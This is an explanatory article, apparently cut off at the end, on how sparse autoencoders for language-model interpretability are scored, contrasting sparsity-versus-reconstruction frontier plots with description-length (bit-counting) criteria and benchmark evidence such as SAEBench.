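# Sparsity and reconstruction as stand-ins for description length in scoring sparse dictionaries

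## How a sparse dictionary is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite the larger network's internal states as sums of a few parts. The parts come from a long fixed list called the dictionary, and researchers hope each entry will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Many different dictionaries can describe the same network, so researchers need a way to compare them. They usually plot the average number of entries used to describe a state against how much of the original state the description loses. A rival proposal is to count the bits needed to write the description. Researchers disagree about how well the first method approximates the second.

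### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has a vector for each token, an ordered list of d numbers called the activation (d is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that SAE researchers still use). The space of all such vectors is called activation space. Most SAE work uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

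In large language models, each of the d numbers (one per neuron) usually can't be read as a separate concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that single-concept neurons seem to be rare in these models and that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. They suggest that the natural unit is a direction in activation space. On this view, each feature (a concept the network represents) has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

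Neural networks are likely to represent features as directions because they consist mostly of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps in between. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with a single weighted sum, whereas a feature stored non-linearly would take more than one step. Word vectors provided early evidence, since subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

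A space of d dimensions can have only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. These features interfere with each other, because an active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but the interference does little harm when few features are active at once. One of their small trained networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were nearly always present, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

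This is still a hypothesis about real models, and it may not hold for every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have more complicated geometry than a single line, although sparse methods can still detect local structure in them.

### Encoding and decoding

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to attack it in language models with an SAE. The SAE has one hidden layer of D units, where D is usually much larger than d. Two equations describe it. The encoder turns the activation x into a code z:

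$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder has one row of weights for each of the D hidden units. For each unit, it multiplies the activation by that row, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function σ, which sets most of the D values to exactly zero. The decoder has one direction for each hidden unit, and these D directions are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by that unit's value in the code, sums the results, and adds a fixed offset.

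A hidden unit together with its direction is called a latent. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is thought to represent. The distinction matters because a latent may not match any feature.

For example, suppose activation space has two dimensions and the dictionary holds the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's rows equal these directions, and every bias is zero. For the activation (3.1, 3.9), the encoder's sums are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. If σ keeps only the largest, the code is (0, 0, 4.98), and the decoder returns 4.98 times (0.6, 0.8), which is about (2.99, 3.98). One latent thus reconstructs the activation with a squared error of about 0.02. If all three latents stayed on, the decoder would return about (6.09, 7.88), roughly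 double the original activation.

### Three measures of a trained SAE

The measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero entries in the code, averaged over tokens. In the tiny case it is 1.

The plainest measure of what the SAE loses is the mean squared error, the average over tokens of the squared distance between x and x̂. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and models, so researchers divide it by the error of a trivial guess that always returns the mean activation x̄. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

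$$FVU = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

An SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than predicting the mean has an FVU of 1. Some sources report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

Loss recovered takes the model's own performance as the yardstick. A language model's loss (its cross-entropy) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same text: once untouched, once with the reconstruction put in place of the activation, and once with the activation removed, meaning set to zero. Then

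$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss with activation removed} - \text{loss with reconstruction}}{\text{loss with activation removed} - \text{original loss}}$$

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use an equivalent formula, and note its two fixed points. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0 percent, and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 100 percent. Many papers skip the ratio and give the plain increase in loss that the reconstruction causes, often under the name "delta loss". (The choice of zero as the floor has its critics.)

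Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists the scores of a released SAE for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80.47, so about one latent in 200 is active on an average token. Its explained variance is 0.75, which makes the FVU 0.25. The model's loss is 2.94 without intervention, 3.05 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 12.44 when the activation is removed. The delta loss is therefore 0.11, and loss recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or about 0.99, even though the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance.

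### How the activation function sets L0

The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Nothing in the ReLU itself keeps the number of active latents small, so the training loss has to do it. One cannot simply add L0 to that loss, because L0 is a count. A slight change to the weights normally leaves the count where it was, and gradient training, which works by following slight changes, gets no signal from it. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the code's values:

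$$\text{training loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

Raising the coefficient λ pushes more latents to zero. With this method, the trainer controls L0 only indirectly, by choosing λ and then measuring the L0 that results. Shrinking every code value and lengthening every decoder direction to match would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so trainers hold each direction at length 1.

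The L1 penalty makes code values too small, an effect called shrinkage, because it penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. If a single latent's correct value is 1 and λ is 1, the training loss is lowest when the latent's value is 1/2. The Gated SAE that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed reduces this bias by splitting the encoder into two paths. One determines which latents are on, the other estimates how strongly they fire, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first.

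TopK removes the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest encoder outputs for each token and set the rest to zero, as in the tiny case above with k = 1. Choosing k sets L0 directly, so the training loss needs only the squared error plus a small term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to describe. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, which is 131,072 values for their batches of 4,096 tokens and k = 32. The number of latents can then vary between tokens, and L0 is k only on average. In one of their SAEs, the count ranged from one latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others, and many of the lowest counts were on the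 marker that opens each text. Because there may be no batch to sort when the SAE is in use, they replace the sorting after training with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest value kept in each of a number of batches.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. It outputs zero for values below the threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. In the tiny case, a ReLU encoder could zero the first two latents, whose sums were 3.1 and 3.9, with a bias of −4, but the bias would also cut the third latent from 4.98 to 0.98 and ruin the reconstruction. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 4 zeroes the same two latents and leaves the third at 4.98.

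Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these thresholds with a penalty on L0 itself. Moving a threshold slightly doesn't change L0 on a single token, which leaves no gradient to train on, but it does change how often the latent fires over many tokens. They estimate that rate of change from the tokens whose encoder sums fall within a narrow window around the threshold. L0 again depends on a coefficient that the trainer has to tune. McDougall and colleagues reduce this tuning with a different penalty, which grows with the squared gap between the number of active latents and a chosen target. Their released SAEs have targets between 10 and 150 and dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to one million latents.

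### The frontier plot

Fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction, so a single pair of scores is not very informative. Researchers therefore fix the type of SAE and the size of the dictionary, train SAEs at different settings of λ or k, and plot each one's error against its L0. The line through the points is the frontier, the best reconstruction the method achieved at each L0. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, scoring every SAE on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens.

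*Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of McDougall's release, explains that the ideal SAE sits in the bottom left corner of a plot of delta loss against L0. If the vertical axis shows loss recovered, the ideal is the top left corner. One can compare two curves vertically, to see which method has higher fidelity at the same L0, or horizontally, to see how many active latents each needs for the same fidelity. The main result for Gated SAEs is a horizontal comparison, in which they needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. When one curve is better along its whole length, papers call this a Pareto improvement. Some methods cannot fix L0 exactly, so Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between those methods' points to compare at an L0 of exactly 128.

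Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, that this plot is typically the main evidence for a new SAE design. They advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents.

### Counting bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applied description length to SAEs. Suppose a sender wants to send an activation to a receiver, up to an error that both have agreed to tolerate, and they share a decoder. The sender runs the encoder and transmits only the code z, and the receiver runs the decoder on z to get x̂. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit z. The formal version also counts the bits needed to transmit the decoder, but the decoder is sent only once, so those bits matter less as the number of activations grows.

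Most of the code is zeros, so the sender can transmit just which latents are active and how strongly, instead of all D values. If every latent were equally likely to fire, identifying one out of 16,384 would take 14 bits, because 2^14 = 16,384, and identifying one out of a million would take about 20. The number of bits needed for each active latent's strength depends on how finely the sender must round it to stay within the agreed error.

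Lossy compression has standard terms for the two sides of this tradeoff. The rate is the number of bits sent, here per token, and the distortion is the error that remains after decoding. For an SAE, the distortion can be the squared error or the increase in the model's loss. A rate-distortion curve plots the lowest possible rate at each level of distortion. A frontier plot has the same layout, with L0 in place of the rate.

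L0 only counts active latents, though, and the rate in bits also depends on the size of the dictionary, how often each latent fires and how precisely its values have to be sent. Of two SAEs with the same error, the one with the lower L0 may therefore not need fewer bits.

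## The case for plotting L0 against reconstruction

Researchers who use the frontier plot want dictionaries whose latents a person can understand. That is hard to measure, so they measure L0 and reconstruction error instead, which is easy. They don't usually claim that L0 counts bits.

### Why sparsity and reconstruction

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the usual argument in the JumpReLU paper, which is that a decomposition has to be faithful to be useful and sparse to be interpretable. Sparsity matters because anyone explaining an activation has to understand every active latent, and 50 latents are less work than 500. Fidelity matters because an explanation of a poor reconstruction may leave out what the model uses. A dictionary can't be checked directly against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. Even Karvonen and colleagues, who criticise the plot, accept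 that training for accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity produces interpretable latents.

Asking people to judge latents is slow. In the JumpReLU paper, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 judgements. Those SAEs together had about 10.6 million latents, so the raters saw roughly one in 26,000. Training also can't optimize human ratings directly, because they provide no gradient, whereas squared error provides one for every batch.

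Language models can stand in for the raters, but Karvonen and colleagues note that such ratings often fail to separate one type of SAE from another. In their timings on a single GPU, the core measures, which include L0 and loss recovered, took 9 minutes per SAE and needed no setup. The whole suite took 110 minutes per SAE, plus about two and a half hours of setup.

Plotting L0 and reconstruction error together also keeps the comparison fair. Ranking SAEs by error alone would mostly favor those with more active latents.

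### When L0 ranks dictionaries as bits would

Under some conditions, ranking SAEs by L0 gives the same order as ranking them by bits. Suppose latent i fires on a fraction p_i of tokens, and the sender spends b bits on the strength of each active latent. If the sender encodes each latent separately, the average number of bits per token is

$$\text{rate} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} H(p_i) + b \cdot L_0, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

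The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active latents. H(p) is the average number of bits needed to send a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability p. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the active latents' values. The fractions p_i add up to L0.

If all D latents fire equally often, each p_i equals L0/D, and specifying which latents are active takes D × H(L0/D) bits. For a given D and b, the rate depends only on L0 and rises with it as long as fewer than half the latents are active, which is true of any SAE in normal use. Each additional active latent adds about log₂(D/L0) + b bits, and this amount falls by only one bit each time L0 doubles. Two SAEs with the same L0 therefore have the same rate, and the one with the lower error is the better compressor. If two SAEs have the same error, the one with the lower L0 needs fewer bits.

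This result depends on the two SAEs having the same width. Doubling D adds about one bit to the index of every active latent, which L0 doesn't count. A wider dictionary also makes low error easier to reach, which is why Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare squared errors across widths. In their extreme example, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could have a latent for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues similarly object that optimising only sparsity and reconstruction favours extremely wide and sparse SAEs. Users of the plot avoid much of this problem by comparing SAEs of the same width.

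The SAEs also need similar precision in their values. When every decoder direction has length 1, rounding any latent's value moves the reconstruction by the same amount as the value changed. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can therefore use about the same rounding, and b will be similar if their values cover a similar range.

Similar firing frequencies are harder to guarantee. Even though latents don't all fire equally often, L0 ranks two SAEs correctly if both spread their activity over their latents in much the same way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more latents active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs, so comparisons between these types only roughly meet this condition.

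### How TopK and JumpReLU made their case

Gao and colleagues fixed the width at 32,768 latents and compared several types of SAE on GPT-2 small. TopK had a better frontier than ReLU and was about level with Gated. When they fixed L0 at 128 and varied the width, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the width. In a third comparison, with 131,072 latents, they plotted the language model's loss instead of squared error. TopK performed best again, and its gains over earlier methods were larger than on squared error.

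They also wrote that a better frontier is not the real goal, which is to find features that are useful for applications such as interpretability. They therefore added other tests:

- For 61 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as its sentiment or language, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer.
- They used a program called Neuron to Graph to describe each latent as a set of short token patterns. They then checked how many of the latent's real activations the patterns caught (recall) and how many of the predicted activations were real (precision).
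- They switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the model's scores for possible next tokens. They hoped for narrow effects.

The results of the first two tests broadly matched the frontier's ranking of TopK above ReLU. TopK generally did better on the 61 questions. At the same width and a similar L0, the token patterns for TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of those for ReLU.

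The best L0 depended on the test. A higher L0 made the token patterns worse, but it improved the scores on the 61 questions and narrowed the effects of switching latents off. The last two trends reversed at an L0 of 512, which is close to the activation's 768 dimensions. The results thus support using the frontier to choose between TopK and ReLU at a given L0, but the frontier can't show which L0 is best.

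Rajamanoharan and colleagues relied on the frontier more heavily. They trained SAEs on three kinds of activation at each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK and consistently better than Gated. This was their evidence that JumpReLU was an improvement, and they used interpretability ratings to check that it had not made the latents harder to interpret. Raters judged whether each latent mostly matched a single concept, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no", and their answers were similar for the three types of SAE. In an automated study of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent and then predicted its activations. The average scores differed only slightly between types, while scores within each type varied widely.

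The human study is too small to support much more than this. With 135 ratings per type, it could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points between two types. The raters found no difference, so their answers are not evidence that a better frontier makes latents *more* interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say it is unclear how well such ratings track what makes an SAE useful.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

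Researchers still argue for new designs in this way. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) favors TopK over ReLU-based SAEs because TopK balances sparsity and reconstruction better. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new training method and reports Pareto improvements on two language models, at three dictionary sizes and four sparsity levels. It measures fidelity by explained variance and recovered loss.

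The gains can be very small. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new type of SAE with the JumpReLU SAEs from which it was initialised, matching L0 to within 1 percent. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, the new SAE has a squared error of 1.69, against 1.71 for the original, and increases the model's loss by 0.165, against 0.168.

Groups that release SAEs follow the same practice. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it a slight Pareto improvement. They plot explained variance and delta loss against L0 separately for dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally improved delta loss, so the tradeoff seen in a frontier can depend on which measure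 of fidelity is plotted.

Results from different papers don't always combine into one ranking. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Gated SAEs and end-to-end SAEs (trained on the language model's output as well as, or instead of, its activations) are each reported to halve L0 relative to a ReLU baseline. Nobody has compared the two under matched conditions or tested whether their gains are additive.

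### Whether frontier gains carry over

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a better frontier predicts better results elsewhere. They trained seven types of SAE at three widths, with L0 from 20 to 1,000, on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Reconstruction was one of their eight measures. Five of the others look for cleanly separated concepts:

- *Sparse probing* asks how well a single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as a person's profession.
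- *Absorption* measures how often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction.
- *RAVEL* tries to change one fact in the model through the latents and leave related facts alone, for example moving Paris to Japan while its residents still speak French.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which, say, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. It switches off the latents tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies the profession.
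- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents tied to one category and checks that only the classifier for that category suffers.

For dictionaries of 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B with L0 below 100, the order on the frontier was clear. BatchTopK was best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (ReLU SAEs trained with a gradually changing sparsity penalty) and plain ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct on their own, came fifth of seven but had the best scores on all five of the tests just listed, especially at L0 between 40 and 200. On SCR and absorption, hierarchical designs like Matryoshka led by 30 to 40 percent. In a smaller reversal, Gated beat P-annealing on loss recovered but consistently did worse on absorption.

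The frontier was a better guide to the lowest-ranked type. ReLU SAEs were worst on loss recovered, and also on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The one exception was sparse probing, where wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best of all. Above an L0 of 100, the frontier did little to distinguish the leading types, because most of them reconstructed about equally well.

The metrics also conflicted as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally rose, but absorption got worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier is "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

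*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found the same kind of mismatch among SAEs with nearly equal fidelity. Its end-to-end SAEs had cross-entropy scores comparable to those of SAEs trained on the model's output only in a short final round, but did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the plot can question the tests that contradict it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's measures and advises against using SCR and TPP at all. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as an SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also tested both measures on synthetic data with known features, using the standard setting of ten latents. TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had learned the true directions, and a perfect dictionary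 scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones.

Reconstruction error is also far less noisy than most other scores. When Chanin trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. A researcher choosing between two close variants may therefore get a more repeatable result from the frontier than from much of the rest of the suite, where the ranking may be due to chance.

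The frontier also covers more of an SAE than tests based on labelled concepts do. Those tests examine only a small share of the latents, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, whereas reconstruction depends on every latent that fires. Their reconstruction trends were also consistent across the two language models, while Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappeared on the smaller one, Pythia 160M. They suspect that this model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

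These replies weaken the evidence from SAEBench but don't overturn it. Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit absorption, but RAVEL's main score was among the seven that could separate close variants, and sparse probing tracked the true features reasonably well on synthetic data. His complaint about noise applies mainly to SAEs that are nearly alike. When he compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs, which differ much more, the measures broadly agreed on the ranking.

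Low noise also doesn't prove that a score measures the right thing, as Chanin himself points out. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a small synthetic experiment in which TopK's error was about a tenth of that of L1-trained SAEs at similar sparsity, yet TopK was no better at recovering the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and latent quality on larger, more realistic synthetic data. A 1 percent gain in reconstruction can therefore be repeatable without being evidence that the latents have improved.

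## The case for counting bits instead

The frontier plot doesn't show which L0 is best or how to compare dictionaries of different widths. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to settle both questions by choosing, among the SAEs that reconstruct well enough, the one whose code takes the fewest bits. They agree that sparser codes are usually shorter, but they think exceptions are common enough that researchers should measure code length directly.

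### The dictionary as part of the message

The proposal treats an SAE as what information theorists call a two-part code. The sparse codes z are like a program's source code, and the decoder is like the compiler that turns source code into something a machine can run. The description length (DL) is the sum of the two parts:

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |Dec|_{\text{bits}}$$

For a language model, the decoder accounts for a tiny share of the description length. A decoder with 16,384 directions of 768 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, takes about 100 million bits. Over a billion tokens, that is about a tenth of a bit per token.

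The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a version of Occam's razor that statisticians use to choose between models. It favours the model that allows the shortest total description of the data. A model that memorises its data gains nothing by this standard, because the memorised data reappear in the description of the model. SAEs also lose some information, so the best SAE is the one with the shortest description among those whose loss stays below the agreed tolerance ε:

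$$MDL_\varepsilon(x) = \min\, DL(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Loss(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that a released SAE for GPT-2 needs at most about 1,400 bits per token, fewer than it would take to send the raw activations or to give every possible activation its own latent.

### Why each latent has to make sense alone

The shortest possible code might be useless to someone who wants to understand a network. A compressor can save bits by letting the meaning of each symbol depend on the others, as a zip file does, and a reader then learns nothing from one symbol alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call independent additivity. The explanation of the whole code has to be roughly the sum of the explanations of its latents:

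$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Here e(z) is whatever counts as an explanation of z. If explanations are English phrases, adding them means putting them side by side, so someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" also understands "big blue ball".

They justify the condition by arguing that people can keep only a few things in mind. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so nobody could study every pair, let alone every larger group. Researchers usually look at the texts on which one latent fires, or switch one latent on and watch what the model does. In both cases, they assume they can ignore the other latents.

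Ordinary SAEs meet the condition because their decoders are linear, so each active latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction regardless of the other latents. Decoders arranged as trees, in which a latent can fire only when its parent does, also meet it because a reader can treat each tree as a unit. Decoders with non-linear layers might compress activations further, but they don't meet the condition because the contribution of one latent would depend on the rest of the code.

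The condition also determines how to count bits. If the reader takes the latents one at a time, the length of the code is the sum of the bits needed for each latent. Because certain latents tend to fire together, encoding them jointly could take fewer bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues do this only within trees, so their count is an upper limit on what an ideal compressor would need.

However, a linear decoder ensures only that the latents' vectors are summed, which is less than the definition requires. The layers that process the reconstruction are non-linear, so two latents together may change the model's output in a way that neither does alone. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on how strongly the others respond.

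### Choosing an SAE in five steps

The selection procedure is as follows:

1. Set the tolerance, the largest loss that is acceptable.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different widths and values of L0, that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance. This gives the precision that the values need.
4. Compute the description length of each SAE from its rounded values.
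5. Choose the SAE with the shortest description.

The fourth step uses entropy, the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for a quantity whose probabilities are known. For each latent i, the researcher counts how often it takes each rounded value α, including zero. If p is the share of inputs on which latent i takes value α, the total is

$$H = -\sum_{i}\sum_{\alpha} p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha$$

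A latent that is off on 99 percent of tokens and always has the same strength when it fires has an entropy of about 0.08 bits per token. If it has four equally likely strengths when it fires, the entropy rises to about 0.10. A latent that fires on half of all tokens, with 32 equally likely strengths, has an entropy of 3.5 bits per token. Entropy therefore depends on both how often a latent fires and how much its strength varies, and it never exceeds one bit per token for an on-off latent.

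All latents share one level of rounding, though. A model may use some latents only as switches and others to represent fine gradations, so rounding the switches more coarsely could save bits with little loss of accuracy. But finding the best rounding separately for thousands of latents would be much harder.

### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and sparsities, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and aimed for a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. About 5 bits per active value were enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by about 0.0001 on average, roughly as much as the error varied between the SAEs.

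The narrow dictionaries had many active latents, and their description length rose linearly with L0, which suggests that most of the bits encoded the strengths of the active latents. The latents were small fragments that could belong to many digits. In the densest dictionaries, they began to resemble the output of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

The widest dictionaries had few active latents, but their codes were long too, because identifying a latent from a longer list takes more bits. Many of their latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest code came from an SAE between these extremes. Its latents resembled pen strokes, longer than the fragments but still general enough to appear in several digits.

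Since all these SAEs had about the same error, choosing by L0 alone would have favoured the near-copies of whole digits. Choosing by description length led instead to the strokes, which Ayonrinde and colleagues consider the more meaningful decomposition.

One small image dataset can't show that this will happen elsewhere. People already know that digits consist of strokes, so they can easily recognise a good answer, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model's activations. The judgement also rests on looking at a random sample of latents, not on ratings or tests of what the latents can be used for. Finally, there was only one tolerance, and the shortest code might have had different latents at a looser or tighter one.

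The procedure's count also leaves out the decoder, which matters more for MNIST than for a language model. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 8 bits per weight, every additional 1,000 latents would add about 105 bits per image, as many as it takes to encode the strengths of 21 active latents. Including the decoder would make the wide dictionaries look worse, so the whole digits would still score worse. It might also move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries, and so towards fragments.

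Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that description length began to rise at about the dictionary width where more latents went dead, meaning they never fired. If that held in general, a rise in dead latents would be an easy way to spot a dictionary that is too wide. They didn't test this systematically, and they suspect it may depend on the dataset.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers in signal processing used description length to choose dictionaries well before SAEs became popular. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, wanted to avoid setting the sparsity and the dictionary size by trial and error. They describe the data Y as a dictionary D, a set of sparse coefficients A and a set of errors E, and they count the bits for all three:

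$$L(Y) = L(E) + L(A) + L(D)$$

The method codes each sample by starting with no active dictionary entries and repeatedly adding the one that shortens the total description most. It stops when no entry would shorten it further, so the bit count determines the number of active entries, without a coefficient λ or a fixed k. After training, the method also removes any dictionary entry that makes the average description longer.

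On a collection of photographs, this left a dictionary of 250 entries and an average of 4.08 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits needed to store a raw pixel value between 0 and 255. Ramírez and Sapiro didn't need to set an error tolerance, because their bit count included the errors, encoded to the precision of the original image.

A second precursor, from research on language models, is "Features as The Simplest Factorization", a note by Bricken, Batson and others in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They had no satisfactory definition of a feature and no way to tell how many features a dictionary should have. A dictionary with too few would miss some features, and one with too many would split real features into pieces. They suggested that defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations might solve both problems. To measure simplicity, they estimated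 the information in the sparse code and in the dictionary and added the two.

They tested this on synthetic data whose true factors were known. They generated sparse vectors, projected them randomly into 32 dimensions, and fitted dictionaries with different sizes and L1 penalty strengths. When they plotted error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best tradeoffs between error and total information, and their directions were closest to the true ones.

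Anthropic presented the result as preliminary and added that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider the minimum in their MNIST experiment to be such a bounce. But MNIST has no known number of features, so they can't check the minimum against one, as was possible with the synthetic data.

### The problem of unequal errors

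The five-step procedure can only compare SAEs within one tolerance, and the comparison is fair only if their errors are close. Suppose one SAE needs 1,000 bits per token and leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained, while another needs 1,200 bits and leaves 15 percent. Neither is better on both measures, so description length alone can't determine which to prefer. A researcher has to train enough SAEs to find several of different widths with nearly the same error. This is easy on MNIST but takes a lot of compute on a large language model. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss, so that a single training run could optimize directly for a short code.

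A researcher could instead vary the tolerance and plot the whole rate-distortion curve for each type of SAE. But if two curves cross, which SAE is better depends on how much error the researcher will accept.

Counting the bits needed to encode the errors, as Ramírez and Sapiro do, removes the need for a tolerance because it measures reconstruction and sparsity in the same unit. If the error is roughly Gaussian and the required precision is fine, halving the error's typical size saves about one bit for each number in the activation, or about 768 bits per token in GPT-2 small. If each active latent takes 14 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, those 768 bits could encode about 36 more active latents.

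This exchange rate assumes that every part of the activation needs to be sent precisely. That is reasonable for a photograph, where the goal is to reproduce the pixels. But some of the variation in a language model's activations may have no effect on its output, and the sender would then use bits to describe it unnecessarily. Setting a tolerance on the model's loss avoids this, but someone must again choose how large the tolerance should be.

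### Short codes that nobody can read

De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, show how far activations can be compressed when nobody has to understand the code. They split GPT-2 small into two parts, as one might to run the early layers on a phone and the rest in a data centre. Each activation has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the phone would have to send 12,288 bits for every token.

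The compressor rounds the 768 numbers and computes a side message of 24 numbers from the current and earlier tokens. The receiver feeds the side message through a small network, which predicts a mean and a variance for each of the 768 numbers. The sender then needs few bits for any number that the network predicts precisely.

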